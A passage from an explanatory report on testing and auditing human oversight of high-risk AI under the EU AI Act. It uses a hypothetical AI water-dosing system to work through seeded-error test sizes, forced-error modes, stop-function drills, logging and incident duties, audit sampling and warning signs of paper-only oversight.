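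For each miss, testers should record where the response failed. Gaube and colleagues distinguish whether the information was available, whether the supervisor noticed it and interpreted it correctly, whether the supervisor could act, and whether the intervention was feasible. If the alert appeared on a page that nobody had open, the display needs to change. If the supervisor saw the alert but wrongly blamed the sensor, the supervisor needs training. Neither change would help a supervisor who couldn't act because their password had expired.

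The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI system. In the control room, a tester could play a colleague who insists that an unusual sensor reading is normal. This is a good way to test whether supervisors will stand by a correct judgment.

### How many seeded errors the test needs

Suppose the utility wants to show that its supervisors correct at least 90% of flagged harmful doses. If their true rate were exactly 90%, their chance of correcting *n* seeded errors in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29. If they correct all 29, the utility can claim a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, meaning that a team with a true rate of 90% or lower would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

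If the plan allows one miss, the calculation has to include every way of missing exactly one error:

0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ = 0.048

The test then needs 46 seeded errors. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| Misses allowed | Errors needed to show at least 80% | Errors needed to show at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 |
| 1 | 22 | 46 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 |
| 3 | 37 | 76 |

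The utility's declared minimum is 80%, so 14 errors without a miss would be enough. However, such a short test would often fail good teams. Supervisors who correct 90% of errors would pass it only 23% of the time. With 90 seeded errors and up to 11 misses allowed, the same supervisors would pass 81% of the time, while a team at 80% would still pass less than 5% of the time. At one error per shift, the longer test takes 30 days.

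The utility must decide before the test how many errors to include and how many misses to allow. If it planned to use 29 errors but extended the test to 46 after one miss, a team that catches 90% of errors would have a 7.2% chance of passing instead of 4.7%. Repeating the 29-error test up to five times would raise the chance to 21%. After a failure, the utility should change something, start again from zero and report both results.

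All these figures assume that the seeded errors are a random sample of the faults that will occur, that every error has the same chance of being caught, and that one result doesn't affect the next. But a tired supervisor may miss three errors in a row, and 29 successes by the best person on the staff show only that this person is good. Four supervisors on every shift means a staff of about 20, so each would face one or two of the 29 errors. The result would describe the team's average, and one weak supervisor could easily go unnoticed.

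### Why frequent, expected errors give a flattering result

The arithmetic also assumes that people behave in the test as they do at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, show how much the two can differ. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, knowing that it was a study and with cancer in half the cases, and missed 12% of the cancers.

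Seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed at work were found by all six readers in the laboratory, so those seven were visible to people looking for them. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. But in laboratory studies, too, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. In Wolfe's earlier experiment with images of tools, the share missed had already more than doubled, to 16%, when one image in ten contained a target, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Other researchers have repeatedly found this effect. Making test errors somewhat rarer therefore helps, but one in ten is still far too many to represent normal work.

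A gap of this size would matter to the water utility. If its supervisors corrected 88% of flagged doses, matching the share of cancers the radiologists found in the laboratory, about 34 harmful doses a year would get past them. At 70%, the radiologists' rate at work, about 70 would, well above the limit of 50. These figures show that a team could honestly pass a test with frequent errors and still be inadequate in use, though they aren't predictions, because reading mammograms is a different job. The utility should treat the result of any test with frequent errors as an upper estimate and ask for a comfortable margin above 80%.

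### Forced errors and airport threat images

AESIA, the Spanish agency, proposes that providers build a "forced error" mode into high-risk systems. When switched on, it makes the system produce some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether people rely on the system too much. In the agency's example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to recognise the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The deployer uses the mode before release and for training. AESIA doesn't specify a number of errors or a pass mark, and the doctor in its example is in the loop, with a proposed dose awaiting a response. An on-the-loop version has to let the wrong dose go ahead, within the simulation, while the supervisor is busy with something else.

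AESIA wants the mode to be available only in test environments, with data and cases like those in real use, because forcing errors in a live system could cause real ones. This is plainly right for a dosing system, since a forced error at a working station would put the wrong dose in people's water.

Airports nevertheless seed errors during live work every day. Their X-ray machines can project an image of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, sets detailed rules for this. The screener must get no warning that a false image is coming. After the screener responds or fails to respond, a message reveals the false image. The projection must not impair the machine's normal functioning, and the system must be able to store each screener's results for at least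 12 months. The regulation, amended since 2015, is still in force.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes three purposes of the false images. They give screeners feedback, measure their performance, and make threats less rare, which should help screeners find them. At many airports, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they can return to work.

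At the European airport in this study, screeners detected 88% of the false images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600, they judged 34% unrealistic, either because the image looked wrong or because they thought no terrorist would hide a weapon that way, such as by laying a gun on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the weapons projected onto loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of those inside bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how often screeners would find real threats, though the scores are still useful for comparing screeners. Control room operators could recognize a seeded fault as a test just as easily, for instance if the false sensor reading always jumped to the same value.

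AESIA's rule and airport practice are easier to reconcile than they look. A forced error changes what the system does, while a projected gun changes only what the screener sees. The bag is as safe as it was before. Live seeding is defensible where the following conditions hold:

- The false information reaches only the supervisor's display, and the AI system and its automatic safeguards continue to use the real data.
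- A correct response does no harm, and someone can undo it quickly.
- The extra work doesn't delay the response to a real fault, and testers can cancel the exercise at once if one occurs.
- Supervisors have agreed to the practice in general and learn the truth immediately after each exercise.

Evans and colleagues took similar precautions. The radiologists had consented, the inserted cases had fictitious names, and the researchers kept those cases out of official reports. The radiologists read these mammograms hours or days after they were taken, so an extra case didn't delay an urgent one.

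The water utility could meet the conditions with one false alert a day, which would add 25 minutes of diagnosis to the existing 48 hours. The valve is harder to test because software that intercepts the closing command during an exercise might one day intercept a real one. It would be safer to let the valve close and briefly supply customers from storage. The utility should run the exercise only when storage is full and no storm is coming. Supervisors must also treat every alert as real, because someone who suspects a drill may take their time.

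All of this can show after launch whether the test result still holds, but it can't replace the test before launch, because the utility would be relying on the supervisors before it knew whether they were any good. If regular seeding is what keeps supervisors alert, the utility can't stop seeding and still quote the success rate it measured with seeding in place.

### Test the stop function, the safe state and recovery

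Even a correct and timely order from the supervisor prevents nothing if the valve sticks. The utility should therefore test the physical part of the control at every station, because each of the 40 valves can fail in a different way. These drills can use properly treated water.

| Drill | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Order the valve to close while the AI system is frozen and the network is down | The valve closes within ten minutes |
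| Leave an alert unanswered | It passes to a second supervisor after five minutes, and the valve starts to close after 60 |
| Set a dose by hand and wait for the AI system's next adjustment | The dose set by hand stays in place |
| Keep the valve closed during heavy demand | Stored water falls slowly enough to last eight hours |
| Close several stations that share a reservoir | The screen shows the correct, shorter time remaining |
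| Leave only three supervisors on duty | Staff manage to switch all 40 stations to hand-set doses |
| Restart a station | The valve stays closed until someone has tested the water and either found the cause or put the station under manual control |

Two hours of the storage drill at peak demand would show how fast the level in a town's reservoir falls, so the drill doesn't have to empty it. If any drill fails, it may well be the one with three supervisors.

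Recovery is easy to overlook because the danger seems to be over once the valve has closed. AESIA asks for a continuity plan alongside immediate deactivation, so that the process the system supports can resume. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how long a fallback can be used while developers fix the fault. The utility would therefore need to find out whether its staff still remember how to dose manually and how many days they could run a station that way.

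The automatic shut-off needs the largest test. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of harmful doses, the utility would need 299 trials without a failure, or seven or eight per station. Technicians can run these by exposing the device to prepared samples of badly dosed water. The trials are tedious, but boredom or suspicion of a test can't affect the device's results as they could a supervisor's, and the supervisors' pass mark depends on how well the shut-off works.

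### When to repeat the test

A test result applies only to the system, staff and alerts that the utility tested. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat a test, and whether a system update or a change of personnel should trigger a retest. The later version of their paper, *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, still lists the timing as unsolved. AESIA says only that staff training and evaluation need special attention when there is a new version of the data or model. The following triggers are a practical minimum.

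| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version or new training data | The catalogue of faults, then the supervisors, using errors typical of the new version |
| Fewer supervisors, longer shifts or a new contractor | The supervisors, under the new arrangement |
| One new supervisor | That person, with forced errors in the test environment, before the first shift |
| New alert threshold | The sensor's detection rate, then the supervisors, against a recalculated pass mark |
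| New valve, control software or network | The stop function, safe state and recovery |

A model update can make supervision harder even if the new version makes fewer mistakes, because supervisors have learned what the old version's mistakes look like, and those that the new version makes may be rarer and less familiar.

A new alert threshold can also change the pass mark. Suppose the utility reduces false alerts to 0.1% and the sensor then flags 85% of harmful doses instead of 95%. To stay within the limit of 50 a year, supervisors would have to correct about 90% of flagged doses instead of 80%. The shortest test would grow from 14 seeded errors to 29. Even a good result from the old test might not apply, because supervisors would have been handling ten times as many alerts.

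Supervisors' skills also fade when nothing changes. No standard sets an interval for retesting, but a yearly test would match the yearly assessment that the EU requires of trading firms. Between tests, live seeding and checks on a sample of past decisions can show whether the utility needs to bring the next test forward.

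## Records, audits and signs that the control exists only on paper

Tests before launch show what supervisors can do. Auditors and regulators also need to know what supervisors did once the system was in use, and they usually arrive long after the shift in question, so they depend on records that the organisation kept at the time. The AI Act requires some of these records. Others are good practice, and a few are records that practitioners expect authorities to request, although no authority has yet enforced Article 14.

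### Legal duties once the system is running

Under *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified the results. It doesn't expressly require other systems to record what a supervisor did. A dosing system could therefore log all 11,520 adjustments a day without recording whether anyone was in the control room.

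The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. The deployer must also monitor the system as the instructions specify and pass relevant information to the provider. Article 26 doesn't mention rosters or training records, but a utility without them would struggle to show that it had assigned competent, trained people with the authority to act.

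The provider also has to monitor the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, it must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include human oversight. This is probably the best legal argument for measuring supervisors after launch, and the contract should state which results the utility reports and how often. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the duties for systems like this one begin.

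**Serious incidents** include deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that identifies one must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the provider's deadlines. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for the disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

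During an investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers who retrain a faulty model to fix it before the authorities have been informed could break this rule. The rule doesn't prevent anyone from closing a valve, because that doesn't change the software.

Water suppliers may have to report most incidents under other rules. Article 73 limits the reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights obligations if the provider of a system listed in Annex III already has equivalent reporting duties under EU law. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the Commission's September 2025 draft would apply this limit to critical infrastructure covered by NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. But Article 73 refers to the provider's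 duties, so a software company that provides the system shouldn't assume the limit applies to it if NIS 2 covers only the utility.

**Access for the authorities.** Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that enforce the Act. *Article 74*, as published on the European Commission's page, entitles them to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, as far as they need these for their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. They also have their general powers under EU product law, which extend to deployers and include unannounced inspections. An unannounced inspection of the control room at night would reveal more about the supervision than the source code, because the inspector could count the people on duty.

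### When these duties start

The duties on logs and deployers begin on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The start date for incident reporting and post-market monitoring is less clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed only three sections of the AI Act, which do not include Article 72 on post-market monitoring or Article 73 on incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore treats both articles as having applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed, so it is unclear which systems these duties cover in the meantime. A provider that learns of a death would be unwise to treat this uncertainty as a reason not to report it.

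The same regulation also moved the cut-off for older systems like this one to 2 December 2027. The cut-off applies by type, so if a provider sells even one unit of a dosing system before then, later units of the same design are exempt too. The 2030 deadline for public authorities will still apply to many town-owned utilities.

South Korea's law is more explicit about proof. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI to arrange human management and supervision, and to prepare and keep documents that can verify their safety and reliability measures. The government announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, so there is little enforcement to learn from there either.

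### What the draft logging standard covers

The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication listed for May 2027. The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change "which does not occur". An unanswered alert therefore counts as an event, and the provider can design the log to record it.

The draft defines traceability mainly in terms of the machine. The logs should let an authority or the provider reconstruct how the system was functioning and verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The only heading in the contents list about people who review results is under remote biometric identification. Another heading covers events that help the deployer monitor the system, and a provider could reasonably include alerts, responses and stops there.

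Where harm is irreversible, the draft requires organisations to keep logs until they can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. If the dosing system slowly drifts towards high doses and people fall ill after nine months, a utility that deletes its logs after six will have lost its records of the beginning of the drift.

Some practitioners want records to show the circumstances of a human decision as well as the event itself. Phiri (2026), *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, many organisations could show that the override happened, but far fewer could show what was on the clinician's screen, which version of the model was running, or whether there was still time to intervene. One participant, Royce Priem,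 argues that the system has to capture the screen and the remaining time at the moment of the override, because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

This seems right for the water network, where the time left to close a valve depends on how fast the water is flowing. Each alert record should therefore include the readings on the screen, the estimated time to harm, the model version and the supervisor's decision. But this is an expectation, not a rule. Phiri has also created a framework for such records, and so has an interest in persuading organisations to keep them.

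### Three questions about the control

Financial auditors commonly check whether a control is well designed, whether it is in place, and whether it operated throughout the period. A supervisor can pass one of these checks and fail another. In its review, Knight Capital confirmed that its controls were in place but didn't check whether they would stop a malfunctioning router.

| Question | Evidence | Status under the AI Act |
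|---|---|---|
| Is it well designed? | The declaration, the timing and risk calculations, the test reports | The provider must document and assess the oversight measures. No authority has yet ruled on whether a success rate is necessary |
| Is it in place? | Rosters, training records, written authority, working alerts and valves | The deployer must assign competent people with training, authority and support. The Act doesn't prescribe the records |
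| Did it operate throughout? | Alert and response logs, interventions, reversals, drills, escalations, suspensions | The deployer must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs. The other records are mostly good practice |

**Design.** The auditor repeats the calculation with current figures. The declaration allows 90 minutes before bad water reaches anyone, but a new housing estate nearer the station may have cut that to 60. The auditor also checks when the utility wrote the declaration. Langer and colleagues warn that audits can rely on justifications that organisations construct afterwards, since any arrangement can look like the best possible in hindsight. A dated declaration with a minimum success rate makes it much harder to construct a justification later.

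An auditor can follow one alert from the sensor to the closed valve and ask whoever is on duty to demonstrate the controls. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists what the evidence should include: a named reviewer, that person's authority, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A document granting authority is easy to produce, so the auditor should also look for an occasion when a supervisor closed a valve without asking anyone and suffered no consequences.

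**Operation.** Checking that the control operates takes the most work because seeing it work on one day proves very little about the whole year. The utility has 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year. A program can compare every shift with the roster if the terminals record log-ins, but an auditor has to sample paper records. If one shift in 20 was understaffed, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one such shift.

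The auditor can then compare records that should agree. The stations are supposed to switch to hand-set doses whenever fewer than four supervisors are on duty. If the log-ins show eleven nights with three supervisors and the suspension log is empty, the utility broke its own declaration on all eleven nights. The auditor can also compare response times with the time the work should take. Diagnosing a normal day's alerts should take 48 staff hours, so if the log shows five, supervisors have probably stopped checking the alerts properly.

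CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft quality management standard for providers, defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out planned activities and achieves planned results, which helps to explain why the auditor needs both kinds of record. Full rosters and completed training courses show that the organisation carried out the activities, but only what happened to the harmful doses shows whether it achieved the result.

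### What two interventions in a month can mean

The water example predicts about 17 harmful doses and 15 justified interventions in 30 days. Suppose the log shows only two interventions. If nothing had changed and each fault were independent of the others, the chance of two or fewer would be less than one in 10,000. Something has probably changed, but the number of interventions alone can't show whether the change is an improvement.

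Other records can help:

| What changed | Timer closures | Shut-off activations |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system improved and sets only two or three harmful doses | Few or none | None or one |
| Supervisors left alerts unanswered | About 14 after harmful doses, and many more after false alerts | About one |
| Supervisors dismissed real alerts as false | Few or none | About 15, nearly all after a dismissed alert |
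| The separate sensor missed most faults | Few or none | About 15, nearly all with no alert before them |

In a normal month the shut-off would activate at most two or three times. The utility should therefore investigate every activation, even though the water was safe, because each one means the sensor or the supervisors missed something.

If supervisors dismissed real alerts and the shut-off was also broken, the log would show two interventions and no activations, just as it does for the improved system in the top row. The utility therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on any of this equipment, such as laboratory tests of tap water, regular tests of the shut-off, and customer complaints about taste or smell. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch similarly recommends collecting feedback from the people a system affects, because they notice things that developers and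 auditors don't.

A normal number of interventions can mislead too. Fifteen valve closures look right, but all fifteen could have followed false alerts while the real faults went uncorrected. Someone has to examine each closure afterwards and record whether it was justified.

The count also varies by chance. With an average of about 15 justified interventions per 30-day period, about 96% of periods would have between 8 and 23. A utility could investigate any count above or below that range. Managers should never make the intervention rate a target, since supervisors can easily meet it by closing a few valves that didn't need closing.

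### Sampling past decisions

An independent reviewer can take a random sample of past decisions and judge whether each was right. If none of 299 sampled decisions is wrong, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, by the same arithmetic as in the shut-off trials. A single error would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

This works well for a system that makes mistakes fairly often. If a welfare office's system got 5% of its payments wrong, a sample of 299 would almost certainly reveal it. At the water utility, one dose in 20,000 is harmful, so a random sample of 299 has only a 1.5% chance of including a harmful dose. The utility would get a clean sample in almost any month, good or bad. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 20,000, it would need about 60,000 clean decisions, which is every decision the system makes in five days.

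It is much better to sample dismissed alerts, where missed faults would collect. Suppose again that supervisors made only two corrections because they dismissed 14 real alerts. Those 14 would be among roughly 3,470 alerts dismissed that month. A random sample of 299 dismissed alerts has a 72% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of about 670 has a 95% chance. At 25 minutes each, 670 checks would take about 280 hours, a tenth of the control room's working time for the month. That is a lot of work but possible, and if the checks find no wrongly dismissed alerts, it becomes far more believable that the system improved. The shut-off records and water tests are still necessary because this sample can't include faults that never raised an alert.

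Someone reviewing an audit sample shouldn't know what the supervisor decided. TechDispatch describes sequential review, in which a second person confirms or challenges the first person's judgment, and parallel review, in which both judge independently. Parallel review is clearly better for an audit sample, because a reviewer who sees "dismissed: sensor fault" on the file will tend to agree. The reviewer should also come from outside the control room and choose the cases, including some from nights and storms.

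TechDispatch treats sampling as practical for large numbers of decisions, but notes that the review usually happens after the harm and that people whose cases aren't sampled may never learn about an error. It recommends samples that represent different groups, closer scrutiny of high-risk or low-confidence cases, openness about the method, and using the findings to improve both the system and its supervisors' training.

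A random sample can include too few cases from a small group to show how often decisions about that group are wrong. If a minority makes up 3% of benefit claimants, a random sample of 299 would include about nine of them. Even if all nine decisions were correct, the auditor could only conclude that the error rate for that group is below 28%. The auditor would have to sample the group separately to learn anything useful about it.

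### Outside audits and institutionalised distrust

TechDispatch calls for regular external audits that cover the people as well as the software. It suggests that auditors examine how far operators depend on the system, whether the interface and the time available let them intervene, and whether training and workplace culture encourage them to challenge the system. For systems that advise people, auditors should also consider whether operators ought to form their own view before seeing the system's.

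Public audits of human oversight are rare. TechDispatch cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of further domestic violence. The Eticas Foundation published this external audit in 2022, drawing on public data and interviews with women who had been through the process. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases.

The 95% agreement rate is as ambiguous as the two interventions at the water utility, because it doesn't show how often the system was right. TechDispatch says only that such close agreement may reflect trust in the tool and raises questions about whether the officers were exercising independent judgment. To settle this, auditors would need to know what happened to the women afterwards, and compare cases where officers departed from the recommendation with cases where they followed it. An organisation that wants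 a useful audit should give auditors access to that information.

TechDispatch also describes a proposal by Johann Laux called institutionalised distrust. The idea comes from democratic theory, where voters can trust a government more because elections, courts and a free press assume that officials may fail or serve themselves. Laux applies the same reasoning to the people who oversee AI and proposes six principles:

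- **Justification:** the organisation reports why it needs the system and what it expects from it.
- **Periodic mandates:** people in supervisory roles, such as auditors, serve for limited terms or rotate, so that they don't grow too close to the organisation.
- **Collective decisions:** several people or bodies take part, which reduces the effect of one person's bias.
- **Limited competence:** each body has a narrow mandate and can't take over the whole process.
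- **Accountability in law:** people can challenge the organisation in court.
- **Transparency:** the organisation discloses how the oversight works, whether it is real or symbolic, and the results of any tests.

The water utility could follow most of these cheaply. It could change its outside auditor every few years, keep the control room manager from choosing the sample, and publish the supervisors' measured success rate. The drawback of rotation is that a new auditor takes time to learn what a normal night looks like. Laux accepts that distrust can't remove all risk from a system. TechDispatch also mentions a study suggesting that the approach may not work where the organisation's norms are biased, since several people with the same prejudice will probably approve the same unfair decision.

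### Warning signs

None of the signs below proves that a control has failed. Each is a reason to look at particular records.

| Sign | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts go unanswered or often pass to the second supervisor | Too few staff, too many false alerts, other duties | Alerts per person in the busiest hours |
| Supervisors clear alerts within seconds | They have learned that alerts are nearly always false | A blind review of dismissed alerts |
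| Shifts have gaps, or one account stays logged in for 20 hours | Staff cuts, unfilled sickness cover, shared passwords | Log-ins against rosters and payroll |
| Nobody has used the stop function, even in a drill | Fear of blame or of a shortage, lack of practice, doubts about the equipment | An unannounced drill |
| Every entry in the shift log has the same wording, or the same time just before handover | Staff fill in the log afterwards | Entries against the automatic log |
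| The conditions for suspension arose, but no suspension followed | Managers put supply first, or nobody had clear authority | Who knew, and who decided to carry on |
| Supervisors never contact colleagues or the system's developers | Isolation, or no route for questions | Whether anyone answers when they do |
| Managers blame a supervisor for an accident that the supervisor couldn't have prevented | The organisation needs someone to hold responsible | The time, information and authority the supervisor had |

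An unused stop function is especially easy to misread, because a plant with no faults would never need it. But the water example predicts about 15 valve closures a month, so a year without any would be extraordinary. An organisation that expects only one real stop every few years can't learn anything from its absence, so it has to rely on drills.

Supervisors' isolation is easy to overlook because it leaves no gap in the records. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on people's relationships, including those among supervisors and between supervisors and developers. A confident-looking score may discourage a supervisor from asking a colleague for a second opinion. Banks draws mainly on sociology and doesn't measure how many errors supervisors catch. Still, a supervisor who can telephone the engineer who built an alert will plausibly understand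 its failures sooner than one who can only file a ticket.

Blaming supervisors who lacked the power to act may be the most serious sign that a control exists only on paper, but it usually appears only after an accident. TechDispatch borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish for an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash, and so protects the reputation of the technology. An auditor can look for this earlier by asking supervisors what would happen to them if they wrongly closed a valve, or wrongly left it open. If they expect punishment either way, they have responsibility without control, even if their training certificates are all on file.
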